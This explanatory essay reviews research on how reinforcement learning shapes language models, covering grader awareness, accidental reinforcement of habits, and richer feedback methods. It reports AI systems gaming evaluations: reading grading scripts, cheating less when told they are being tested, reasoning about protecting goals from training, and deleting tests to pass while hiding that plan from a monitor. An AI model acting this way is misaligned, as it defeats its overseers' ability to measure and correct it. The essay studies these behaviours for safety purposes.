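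Models also write about their graders without being prompted. OpenAI and Apollo Research's 2025 anti-scheming paper documents such reasoning in o3's training, and some versions of the model often searched for the grading script and read it. In Højmark and colleagues' tests, designed to bring out reward-seeking, the two o3 versions reasoned about the grader in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts and acted to satisfy it in 39 to 42 percent.

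A model's written reasoning does not always show that it is thinking about the grader. According to Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, as summarised by Højmark and colleagues, a monitor that reads the model's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. Thinking about the grader was therefore helping that model score well, so selection would strengthen the habit.

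In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) report that in transcripts of ordinary behavioural tests, GLM-5.3 occasionally considered how training on its present actions might affect later models. It reasoned, for example, that a bad action now could be reinforced and become more likely in future, and took this into account in deciding what to do. They hadn't tried to produce such reasoning, and the tasks didn't mention training.

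A scheming AI needs this ability, because it can protect a goal from training only if it can anticipate what training will do. But Højmark and Newman did not conclude that GLM-5.3 was scheming. In their examples, the model seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers shared. Their best guess is that the reasoning grew out of elaborate thinking about graders during reinforcement learning, though they present this as one hypothesis among several. They studied the finished model and couldn't watch the habit develop, so they want developers to search the training transcripts.

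Whether a model believes it is being tested can also affect how often it cheats. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task that invites cheating, telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate at which Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut fell from 34 to 7 percent of attempts, while the rate for Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The drop is consistent with a motive to look good to evaluators, but Fable 5.2 may instead have taken the line as a hint that shortcuts were unwelcome.

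### Motives that come from text

On another view, outcome rewards create few motives and mostly change how often a model acts like each of the characters it learned from text. Anthropic's persona selection model treats training as a search for the kind of assistant that would behave as the training examples do. This could explain why rewarding one kind of cheating can make a model dishonest in other ways. In human writing, people who cheat on one thing tend to be dishonest about others, so rewarding the cheating makes a dishonest character more likely. An honest character could also cheat in this way if the prompt permits it.

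*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* takes a similar view and treats motivations as the high-level features a model uses to simulate a character. Rewards can only affect characters that appear in the model's attempts, so a developer who makes good characters common before reinforcement learning begins influences which motives the rewards can strengthen.

There is good evidence that text can install traits without any rewards. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied a version of Google's Gemini that had only supervised fine-tuning. It had three traits that other models lacked, including confusion about the date and a tendency to blackmail in a contrived scenario. Those two came largely from the model that wrote the example answers. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers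 removed the traits, while deleting the prompts did not. Filtering out visibly bad examples also worked poorly, so the text evidently carried the traits in ways that a search for bad behaviour didn't catch.

Developers already use text to shape their models' character deliberately. Anthropic has Claude generate some of its own fine-tuning data and trains it on documents about itself, and OpenAI teaches its models a written specification of how to behave. Text can carry more bits than a scalar reward, so it can distinguish between motives that earn identical scores on every correct test. For example, a document can include an example of the assistant reporting a faulty test even when it loses the reward by doing so.

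However, a model can learn such a statement without acting on it. In early experiments, Højmark and colleagues found that their documents reliably changed a model's answers to direct questions, but often failed to change its behaviour on tasks until they altered the method. Later rewards can also counteract the text. Both versions of o3 were trained on the same kinds of documents, but the one with more reinforcement learning gave far more weight to the grader's wishes. The earlier version already leaned slightly towards the grader, so the rewards may have strengthened an existing tendency. But an increase from 16 to 78 points is too large to treat the character a model learned from text as fixed once reinforcement learning begins.

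## Finding behaviours that were reinforced by accident

Rewards also reinforce habits that serve no motive. If a model writes "let me see" in an attempt that passes, the phrase becomes more likely along with the reasoning that solved the problem, because one reward applies to the whole attempt.

Accidental reinforcement resembles genetic hitchhiking, which John Maynard Smith and John Haigh analysed in 1974. Offspring that inherit a favourable mutation usually inherit the DNA around it too, so nearby neutral variants become common because of where they are. Recombination, the shuffling of DNA between paired chromosomes, tends to separate genes that lie far apart, but a favourable mutation can spread through the population before recombination separates it from its closest neighbours. New attempts have a similar effect to recombination in reinforcement learning. Whenever the model succeeds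 without writing "let me see", or writes it and fails, the reward provides some evidence that the phrase doesn't matter.

### Why a neutral phrase can still spread

Suppose a phrase appears in a share q of attempts, and a single parameter controls how often. Let s be 1 if an attempt contains the phrase and 0 if it doesn't. The slope of the attempt's log-probability along that parameter is s − q, so with reward R and baseline b the average update is

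E[ (R − b)(s − q) ] = Cov(R, s) = q(1 − q)(p₁ − p₀)

where p₁ is the pass rate of attempts with the phrase and p₀ the pass rate of attempts without it. As before, the baseline drops out of the average. If the phrase makes no difference to success, p₁ equals p₀ and the average update is zero. What the phrase gains from successes, it loses through failures.

A real update uses only a few attempts, so the gains and losses often don't balance exactly. Suppose four of eight attempts succeed and four contain the phrase, with no connection between the two. Of the 70 equally likely ways to distribute the phrase, 16 put it in exactly three of the successes and one puts it in all four. The phrase therefore has a 17 in 70 chance, or 24 percent, of appearing in at least three successes, and the same chance of appearing in at most one.

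When four of eight attempts succeed, GRPO gives each success a weight of 1 and each failure −1. At a learning rate of 1, a phrase that appears in three successes and one failure rises from 50 to 56 percent of attempts. If it appears in all four successes and no failures, it rises to 62 percent. The next group starts from the new frequency, and without a KL penalty nothing pulls it back towards 50. These steps add up to a random walk, much like genetic drift in biology.

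The typical size of this drift grows with the square root of the number of attempts, while the effect of a real difference in pass rates grows in proportion to that number. If the phrase and success each occur in about half of attempts, a difference of d in the pass rate overtakes drift after roughly 1/d² attempts. A difference of one percentage point therefore takes about 10,000 attempts, and over the 5.3 million attempts in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, a difference of 0.04 points would be enough. This makes chance a much better explanation for a common habit in a small run than in a large one. A rare habit, or one confined to a few tasks, can still drift a long way in a large run.

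Drift can also give one correct solution a small lead, which selection can then widen through the feedback loop that Li and colleagues describe. Any incidental phrasing in that solution spreads with it, even if another solution would have worked equally well.

### Four causes and their signs

| Cause | Result of repeating the run | Other signs |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | The habit rises in some runs and falls in others | Attempts with the habit score no better than attempts without it |
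| Correlation with success | The habit usually rises | Attempts with the habit score higher on the same task |
| Shared parameters | The habit usually rises | It spreads to situations where no reward favours it |
| Bias in the algorithm | The habit rises in nearly every run | It also rises under random rewards, and stops when developers change the formula |

The causes can combine. Soubki and colleagues trained a half-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a suggested answer, and only correct answers earned a reward. They varied how often the suggestions were correct, with three runs of 12,800 attempts at each level of accuracy, then tested whether the model followed wrong suggestions.

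When the suggestions in training were right 10 or 25 percent of the time, the trained models ignored them. At 50 percent, one run in three produced a model that followed nearly every wrong suggestion, and at 75 and 90 percent two runs in three did. Models trained without suggestions learned to answer 99 percent of the questions correctly, so the arithmetic was learnable. The training data rewarded copying, but which runs learned to copy seems to have been a matter of chance. Such a run can also get stuck, because if all eight attempts copy the same suggestion, every advantage is zero and nothing pushes the model back towards arithmetic.

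Copying isn't reinforced purely by accident, since it earns rewards by itself whenever the suggestion is right. A second experiment, by Soubki and colleagues, comes closer to purely accidental reinforcement. They tracked 15 features of a model's internal activity during training on school mathematics. Features that were associated with correct answers at the start generally grew stronger over the first three to five updates, those associated with wrong answers generally weakened, and five unrelated ones stayed near their starting levels overall.

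To account for such changes, they use the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average value of a trait. Let ω be an attempt's probability after an update divided by its probability before. For a trait that depends only on the text, the change in its frequency is

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

This follows because the new frequency is the average of ωs and the average of ω is 1. In the arithmetic runs, the estimates came within 0.016 of the measured changes. But the equation holds whatever caused the probabilities to change, so it can't distinguish the effect of rewards from drift or a biased algorithm. It also requires the updated model, and Soubki and colleagues present it as a way to account for changes that have already happened, not to forecast them.

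### How goblins spread through ChatGPT

The best-documented case from 2026 involves both correlation and shared parameters. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1, and its use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4. An optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions, so mentions were about 78 times as common per response with that personality as without it.

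OpenAI then compared attempts at the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the attempts with these words higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets. OpenAI had applied this reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but the words also became more common without the prompt, by nearly the same proportion. The model uses the same parameters with and without the prompt, so a change learned in one case can easily carry over to the other.

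Silver foxes may be a biological parallel. From 1959, Dmitry Belyaev bred them only for tameness, and within a few generations they also had floppy ears and curled tails, perhaps because some genes affect several traits.

The goblin habit could also spread through later training, because developers reuse model outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did.

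### Answers that grow longer

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) traced some of the growth in answer length during training, which can look like a sign of deeper reasoning, to a bias in GRPO. The usual GRPO loss divides each attempt's contribution by its number of tokens. If two failures each have an advantage of −0.77, each token gets a weight of −0.00077 in a failure of 1,000 tokens and −0.00019 in one of 4,000, so training discourages each token of the long one only a quarter as strongly. Among successes, the same division favours short answers.

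Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems with the usual loss and with a corrected version called Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by answer length or by the group's standard deviation. Under the usual loss, answers kept getting longer after the reward gains slowed. The corrected version curbed this growth and made wrong answers much shorter without hurting accuracy. They also checked five open-source implementations of PPO, an older policy gradient method, and found that all five divided by length, although the PPO formula does not.

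The bias doesn't explain all of the growth in length, because answers still became longer as rewards rose with the corrected loss. The bias may not have affected R1-Zero at all, since the training formula given in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) doesn't divide by length.

Long wrong answers are weak evidence for the bias, because as a model improves, the problems it still gets wrong are the harder ones, which probably take more tokens. This may explain a result in *R²PO* (2026), where wrong answers to 100 school-level problems lengthened from 281 to 295 tokens between an early and a later stage of GRPO training, while correct answers stayed at 212. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that longer answers were more often wrong on six sets of mathematics problems, even when they ended well before the token limit.

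*RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that training on both successes and failures produced longer answers than training on successes alone, as the bias predicts.

### Mixed languages and the word "wait"

R1-Zero sometimes switched between English and Chinese within a single piece of reasoning. Its base model had learned from text in both languages, and DeepSeek had rewarded correct answers and the required format, but not the use of any particular language.

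DeepSeek-R1's developers added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language and tested its effect on a 7-billion-parameter model. Without the reward, the model's reasoning became less consistent in language as training went on. With it, consistency held steady, mathematics scores stayed about the same and coding scores fell slightly. The drop could mean that mixing languages helped a little or that a second objective interfered with the first, or it could be noise. Repeating the comparison with several random seeds would help to separate these possibilities.

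R1-Zero almost never used the word "wait" early in training, used it occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and used it far more after step 8,000. DeepSeek interprets this as a new form of reflection. But DeepSeek also doubled the token limit at step 8,200, and answers became much longer at that point, which may have contributed to the increase.

The count of ten reflective words, including "wait" and "mistake", rose five- to sevenfold over R1-Zero's training run. If DeepSeek counted them per answer, their rate per token fell, since answers grew about eighteenfold over the first 8,000 steps. Liu and colleagues found "wait" and "aha" in the base model's answers before any reinforcement learning. They also found that R1-Zero's answers with more reflection weren't necessarily more accurate.

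### Strange words in reasoning

The Decoder reports that in OpenAI's anti-scheming study with Apollo Research, OpenAI's reasoning models used words such as "illusions", "marinade", "overshadow" and "vantage" far more often than they appear in ordinary web text. The models often used "watchers" to mean human overseers, but the meaning of "illusions" varied between passages.

*Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) proposes six explanations for odd wording in models' reasoning, each of which could be partly true. The model may have developed a more efficient language, or picked up useless words that happened to accompany good reasoning. It may use filler to get away from a line of thought that isn't working. The other possibilities are deliberate concealment, natural drift in the language, and conflict between tendencies in the model. Removing the words should hurt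 performance badly if they contribute to the reasoning, and barely affect it if they are useless by-products.

A small experiment posted on the forum LessWrong tested whether the odd text comes from compression. Developers often penalise length, which might push a model to fit more into each token, so its reasoning should use a more varied mix of tokens, with higher entropy. The reasoning of Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning had about 0.7 bits less entropy per token than that of an instruction-tuned version. The experimenter considers this only weak evidence against compression, because training may first remove decorative variety and only later compress what remains. The calculation also ignores the order of the tokens, and it used Qwen models, not the OpenAI models with the strangest vocabulary.

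In another informal test, a user scattered "disclaim", "marinade" and similar words through a request to o3. The model ignored them, but when the user substituted other random words, it pointed out the nonsense words, and they influenced its answer. This suggests that o3 treats its own odd words partly as filler, though the same word could be filler in one place and meaningful in another.

According to Meta's report on the Code World Model, as quoted by a commenter on 1a3orn's essay, gibberish usually lowers rewards and therefore declines early in training. It can increase later, when some attempts that contain it succeed, especially on long software tasks.

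Models from other developers have the same problem as OpenAI's. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* compared 14 models and found that R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often wrote nonsense phrases and stray foreign characters before giving a coherent answer. Claude models were more legible. Published excerpts may exaggerate how common such text is. One participant in the discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours* accepts that the strange text is real but considers the examples cherry-picked.

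*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) shows stories with non-English tokens in the middle of English sentences after training against an automated judge, and a measure of repetition rose from 11.5 to 13.6. The paper calls both reward hacking. But if the tokens had no effect on the judge's scores, they could have spread by chance. Scoring the same stories with the tokens removed would show whether they raised the score.

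### Testing for each cause

A developer who suspects that a behaviour was reinforced by chance can repeat the run with other random seeds. If a neutral behaviour became more common in the first run, there is a one-in-four chance that it also does so in two repeats, so three matching runs are weak evidence against chance. With five repeats, the chance that it becomes more common in all of them falls to 3 percent. Repeating an entire frontier run would be too expensive, but a developer can start several short runs from the same checkpoint.

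Runs with random rewards, like those of Shao and colleagues, can help expose a biased algorithm, but they should start from the same checkpoint as the original run. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two nearby checkpoints of OLMo 2 on identical attempts with identical random rewards and got different results.

Removing a habit and measuring the reward shows whether the model still depends on it. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* describes such a test on a model that had learned to approve or reject loans according to a hidden rule, for example that only Canadians should get one. The model applied the rule 99.5 percent of the time when it reasoned first. When the experimenter made it answer immediately, it applied the rule 73.6 or 81.3 percent of the time, depending on the prompt. The essay concludes that the reasoning had become mostly unnecessary, and attributes the drop to the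 unfamiliar format.

That conclusion is too strong. If blind guessing would be right half the time, removing the reasoning eliminated 37 to 52 percent of the model's advantage over guessing. A fairer test would also give the model some training in answering immediately, which would reduce the effect of the unfamiliar format.

Small effects also take many attempts to detect. When the pass rate is near 50 percent, a difference of one percentage point reaches two standard errors only after about 20,000 attempts with the habit and 20,000 without it.

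Tracking how often a habit appears across checkpoints takes less work, provided that the prompts stay the same. Counting it per token as well as per answer keeps longer answers from inflating the result. The prompts should include situations that the reward doesn't cover, since that is how OpenAI discovered that its models' habit of mentioning goblins had spread. A jump in frequency can also help identify the cause if it coincides with a change in the token limit, the data or the reward.

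### What the remedies cost

Larger groups of attempts reduce drift. Quadrupling the number of attempts per group halves the typical chance movement in each update but requires four times as much sampling. Larger groups don't prevent training from reinforcing a habit that really correlates with reward. Crediting individual steps can separate a useful step from the phrases around it, but developers need a reliable way to judge steps.

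To target a known unwanted trait directly, Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting λs from the reward, where s measures the trait and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Someone must first notice the trait and build a detector for it, and too large a λ can reduce task performance. A length penalty would probably remove much useless reasoning, but *Vestigial reasoning in RL* warns that it could also encourage a model to hide more meaning in fewer tokens.

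Penalties can hide a problem without solving it. The same essay describes an OpenAI experiment in which a model learned to pass programming tasks by deleting the tests. After training against a monitor that penalised any mention of this plan, the model wrote long, apparently sincere attempts to solve the problem and then deleted the tests anyway.

Correcting the source is better when developers can find it. Removing GRPO's division by length takes a small code change and no extra attempts. OpenAI withdrew the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training, so the company had to add an instruction about goblins to that model's prompt in Codex, its coding tool.

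## Choosing feedback that carries more than pass or fail

Many accidental habits spread because a single reward applies to a whole attempt. Developers can prevent some of this with feedback that grades parts of an attempt separately or explains what went wrong. The table gives the maximum information that several kinds of feedback could convey about an attempt of ten steps and 1,000 tokens.

| Feedback on the attempt | Most bits it can carry |
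|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 1 |
| Pass or fail, plus an estimated chance of success at each step | 1, plus whatever earlier rewards taught the estimator |
| Position of the first wrong step | 3.5 |
| Ten yes-or-no criteria, added up with equal weights | 3.5 |
| Ten yes-or-no criteria, kept separate | 10 |
| A critique of 50 tokens | about 150 |
| A teacher's correction at every token | about 1,000 |

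The last two rows assume 3 bits for each token of the critique and 1 bit for each corrected token. As with worked solutions, many of those bits may concern phrasing.

### Estimating the outcome early

A value function estimates the chance that an unfinished attempt will succeed. If the estimate drops from 60 to 20 percent when the model adds a line, that line gets a credit of −0.4. Training can then discourage the line without discouraging the good ones before it.

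Developers usually train a second model, called a value model, to predict the final reward from each partial attempt. Because this takes no new labels, it adds no information about the task beyond what earlier rewards provided. PPO relies on a value model, and *DeepSeek-R1* compares it with GRPO on mathematics problems. A setting called λ controls how much PPO relies on the value model's predictions rather than the actual outcome. At the usual 0.95, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO. At 1.0, where the value model supplies only a baseline, PPO did nearly as well as GRPO, so relying on the predictions seems to have hurt. DeepSeek argues that a model often revises its earlier work during long reasoning, which makes a partial attempt a poor predictor of the final reward.

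A developer can also estimate the chance of success at each step by having the model finish the attempt from there several times. *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs by Stepwise Correction* (2024) lists four projects that labelled steps automatically this way. Each continuation earns its own reward, so the method supplies new bits, but running eight continuations from each of ten steps takes 80 extra partial attempts.

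He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *IAPO*, give each token credit for how much more certain it makes the model of its answer. They have the model answer immediately, once without the token and once with it, and measure the drop in the answer's entropy. Adding this credit to the ordinary reward made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's reasoning on GSM8K 47 percent shorter without reducing accuracy. However, the credit depends on certainty, not correctness, so a token that commits the model to a wrong answer also gets credit, which the ordinary reward has to outweigh.

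### Grading each step

A process reward model judges whether each step of a solution is correct. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had a version of GPT-4 write solutions to competition problems with one step per line. People marked each step as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first negative one. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 to predict these marks, using about 800,000 marks from 75,000 solutions. The resulting model scores a new solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct.

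When this model picked the best of many sampled solutions, its choice was correct on 78.2 percent of 500 held-out problems. On questions from recent mathematics and science exams, with 100 samples each, it scored 72.9 percent, compared with 63.8 percent for a model trained only on whether final answers were right and 61.3 percent for a majority vote. These results show that step labels help to choose among solutions, but Lightman and colleagues did no reinforcement learning with the scores, so they did not show whether the labels also help to train the model that writes the solutions.

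If labeling stops at the first mistake, a ten-step solution can be labeled in only 11 ways, because the first mistake can come at any of the ten steps or not at all. The labels therefore carry at most log₂ 11, or 3.46 bits. Suppose 5 percent of solutions are correct and the first mistake in the others is equally likely to come at any step. A pass-or-fail reward then carries 0.29 bits, while the step labels carry 3.44. Step labels add the most information on hard problems, where outcome rewards carry the least.

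DeepSeek tried process reward models for R1 and gave them up for three reasons. First, general reasoning doesn't divide neatly into steps. Second, judging whether a step is right is hard, because automatic labels may not be good enough and human labels are too expensive at scale. Third, a learned judge leads to reward hacking, so developers have to keep retraining the judge. DeepSeek still found these models good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search, which agrees with Lightman and colleagues' results. Labels that end at the first mistake also fit R1 poorly, because R1 often corrects its own mistakes.

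*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) gives a theoretical result suggesting that developers may lose less than expected by doing without step labels. A learner that receives only the total reward of each attempt can look for step rewards that add up to those totals, then train on them as if they were real. If the data cover the situations that matter, this takes no more data than training on real step rewards, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps. Those factors can be large. In the paper's bound, the number of attempts needed for a given accuracy grows with the cube of the number of steps, so a task with ten times as many steps could take a thousand times as many attempts.

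Textbooks differ on whether step rewards are easy to game. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* rates process reward models as harder to hack than outcome reward models, while *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that they can teach a model to write steps that only look plausible. Both can be right, because the first compares two learned reward models, whereas DeepSeek's alternative to a process reward model was an answer key, and plausible writing doesn't affect whether an answer matches the key. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes replacing the learned model with a program that checks each step against the types of input and output the step declares. The program is much harder to fool, but it can still pass a step that is a bad idea.

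A model can also exploit summed step scores by writing more steps, for example when every plausible step earns 0.9. Potential-based shaping prevents this by rewarding only changes in a measure of progress, Φ. Over a whole attempt, these rewards add up to Φ(end) − Φ(start). If Φ is the same at every ending, they can't change which policy is best. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* presents this guarantee as support for process reward models, but it doesn't apply when developers add up raw step scores.

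### Adding up a rubric

Medical advice and scientific explanations rarely have a single correct answer that a program can check. Developers can instead write a rubric, a list of criteria such as "tells the patient when to seek urgent care", and have a language model judge whether a response meets each one. GRPO needs a single number for each response, so developers usually add up the verdicts.

Suppose there are ten independent criteria and an answer meets each of them half the time. Kept separate, the verdicts carry ten bits. There are 1,024 equally likely patterns of verdicts, of which 252 have a total of five but only one has a total of zero. The entropy of the total is

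H = −Σₖ (C(10, k)/1024) log₂ (C(10, k)/1024) = 2.71 bits

so adding up the verdicts discards 7.29 of the ten bits. The total reveals only about 0.08 bits about whether the answer met any particular criterion.

Unequal weights of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 preserve all ten bits, because every pattern of passes and failures has a different total. But the update still multiplies the whole attempt by that total, without identifying which criteria produced it.

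A single overall verdict carries less information than a sum of scores on separate criteria. *Rubric Curriculum RL* considers a judge that picks the better of two answers by weighing K equally important criteria together. The verdict provides about 1/K² as much Fisher information (a measure of how precisely a quantity can be estimated) about the gap between the answers on one criterion as a direct comparison on that criterion would, or about 1 percent with ten criteria. Sums do have one advantage. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) points out that the judge's errors on different criteria partly cancel if they are independent.

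Adding up the scores for separate criteria also lets an answer compensate for a serious omission. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes how an answer that misses a critical criterion can recover the lost reward by meeting easier ones. One remedy is to give credit for a group of criteria only if the answer meets all of them. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains on one group of criteria at a time, so that high scores in one group can't offset low scores in another.

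*CoCA* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) keeps the criteria separate in the update. It compares each answer with the rest of its group on every criterion, which gives the answer a positive or negative credit for each. To divide that credit among the answer's tokens, it adds the criterion to the prompt and measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change at each position. Tokens where the probabilities change most get most of the credit. On seven medical and scientific benchmarks, this method scored 4.2 percent higher on average than ordinary rubric training. It needs an extra pass over each answer for every criterion that it treats separately.

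None of this helps if the judge is wrong. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, gpt-oss-120b. They then measured the share of criteria newly marked as met by the training judge that a panel of three frontier models unanimously rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent without rising.

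Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for things the answer never stated, or accepted a related topic in place of the specific point. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

The stronger judge didn't make up for what the rubric left out. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges rating the answers without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. More criteria of the same kind would add bits but could make this worse.

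### Critiques that change a prompt

A critique can explain how to fix a mistake, which a score can't do even if the model gets one at every step. Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* describes Feedback Descent, a method for improving a piece of text. An evaluator writes comments on the best candidates so far, and a language model uses the accumulated comments to write a new candidate. The model's weights don't change, so everything the system learns is in the text.

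In one test, the text described a molecule, and the goal was a drug-like molecule that binds tightly to a given protein. One candidate scored 5.04 and another 4.24. The feedback also showed that the higher-scoring candidate was more drug-like but bound less tightly, probably because it lacked a basic amine. This suggests keeping the higher-scoring candidate's overall structure and adding an amine. Feedback Descent used 3.8 times fewer runs of the binding simulation, on average, than REINVENT, a reinforcement learning method for designing molecules.

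The feedback accounts for only part of the saving. The language model that wrote new candidates had already learned a great deal of chemistry, and the comments included computed properties that the reward left out. The count also excludes the cost of running the language model. The comparison is still relevant to developers whose simulations or experiments cost far more than running the model.

Feedback Descent can also improve prompts. GEPA does this too, by keeping a population of prompts and having a language model revise them in response to critiques. The two methods did about equally well on four tasks, and Feedback Descent did better than GRPO. A developer can read an improved prompt and easily undo the change. But the prompt can only bring out abilities the model already has, and the model has to process it on every request.

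*Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (Sayana, Todi and Jash, 2026) uses GRPO to update the weights of a small model that writes prompts for a larger, frozen model. The small model's input includes some of its earlier prompts, with their rewards and written critiques. On a bracket-completion task, accuracy was 63 percent with the original prompt, 79 percent with GEPA and 91 percent with this method. On a logic task, the figures were 53, 68 and 90 percent.

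However, the logic task, which had the largest gain, didn't use the stored critiques. Sayana and colleagues report that the critiques mainly sped up training, by up to 2.4 times, and improved the final results only modestly. Some of the test sets had fewer than 50 examples.

### Critiques that change the weights

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* turns feedback into a target for every token. Suppose a model writes a program and gets back a message that line 73 divided by zero, along with the input that caused the error. The training program shows the same model the question and this message, then calculates how likely each token of the original program is now. The credit for a token is

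log [ π(token | question, feedback, earlier tokens) / π(token | question, earlier tokens) ]

so tokens that the model would avoid after reading the message become less likely. The model doesn't have to write a new attempt, and the extra calculation adds little time.

On competitive programming problems, Qwen3-8B reached 48.8 percent accuracy with self-distillation and 41.2 percent with an improved version of GRPO. Self-distillation matched GRPO's final accuracy after a quarter as many attempts. When the only feedback was pass or fail, the method used successful attempts as hints for failed ones, and average accuracy on science and tool-use tasks was 70.2 percent, against 66.6 for GRPO. After five hours of training on biology questions, however, Qwen3-8B scored 56.8 percent with self-distillation and 59.9 with GRPO.

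Unlike GRPO, the method can also learn before the first success, because each failure may come with a different error message. On very hard programming problems, training on a single problem's error messages found a solution in about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling needed.

Zhu and colleagues got the opposite result when they gave the teacher model the rubric instead of feedback on the attempt. Qwen3-8B's average score fell from 55.3 to 50.4 percent. Combining this teacher with ordinary rubric rewards gave 56.7 percent, compared with 60.3 percent for the rubric rewards alone. This is likely because a rubric, unlike an error message, is the same for every answer and doesn't show which criteria a particular answer missed.

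They also prove that moving towards a better teacher can make a model worse. Suppose that, when asked for a prime between 8 and 14, the model now answers 9 with probability 50 percent and 11 and 13 with 25 percent each. A teacher with extra information answers 9 with 39 percent, 11 with 60 percent and 13 with 1 percent. The teacher is right 61 percent of the time and the model 50 percent. But a natural gradient step a tenth of the way towards the teacher lowers the model's pass rate to 48 percent, because it reduces the probability of 13 more than it raises that of 11. Matching the teacher exactly would still raise the pass rate to 61 percent, so this effect can explain an early decline better than a lasting one.

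The model can also write a new attempt after reading a critique, as in *MulFeRL* (2026). This takes more sampling but gives the grader another attempt to check.

### Corrections from a teacher

When a stronger model is available, it can correct the student at every token without any written feedback. The simplest way is to fine-tune the student on the stronger model's answers. DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 800,000 examples, most of them from R1, and it reached 72.6 percent on AIME 2024. The same base model reached only 47.0 percent after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

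On-policy distillation, which Zhu, Alur and Kang used to train tiny adapters, corrects the student's own attempts instead. At each token, training reduces the KL divergence of the student's probabilities from the teacher's. The student therefore gets corrections in situations its own mistakes lead to, which the teacher's answers might never include.

*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes three versions of the method. At each position, they compare the teacher and student on only the token the student wrote, on a short list of likely tokens, or on the whole vocabulary. Using the whole vocabulary gives the most information but takes a lot of memory. For a 10,000-token attempt and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each model must produce a billion probabilities.

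The number of corrected tokens overstates how much a student learns. *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains that corrections at two different points can produce nearly the same update, and that others reflect quirks of one attempt. In *DIAL-OPD* (2026), a small student reached 30.2 percent with corrections on every token and 38.4 percent with corrections on a random 80 percent of them. The gain may have come from the added randomness. It isn't evidence that the omitted corrections were harmful, because a random selection gives an update that points, on average, in the same direction as the update from all the tokens.

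Selecting tokens by their content gives clearer evidence. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compares a small teacher before and after reinforcement learning, and trains a student to favour the tokens that became more likely. This can transfer what a small model learned to a larger one. In *Not Every Token Is Worth Distilling*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) corrected the student only at the 10% of positions where the two versions of the teacher differed most. This worked better than correcting every position in seven of eight settings, and equally well in the other.

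A developer of the most capable models may not have a stronger model to distill from. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical but that surpassing existing models may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

### How AlphaZero made its own teacher

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, learned from self-play and had no stronger teacher. It used a form of expert iteration, in which its neural network learned to imitate the moves that its own search preferred. The network also learned to predict who would win. Leaving out a penalty on large weights, the loss for each position was

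(z − v)² − Σₐ π(a) log p(a)

where z is the result of the game, v is the network's prediction of it, π(a) is the share of the search that went to move a, and p(a) is the probability the network gave that move.

The result of a chess game carries at most log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, since it can be a win, a draw or a loss. The search results carry far more. If the network gives a move 10 percent and the search raises it to 60 percent, leaving the others in proportion, the KL divergence of the search's distribution from the network's is 1.08 bits. Fifty such positions would add up to 54 bits in one game.

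The rules of the game determine the best moves, so the bits that identify them come from computation. Game results were still necessary because they trained the value estimates that guided the search.

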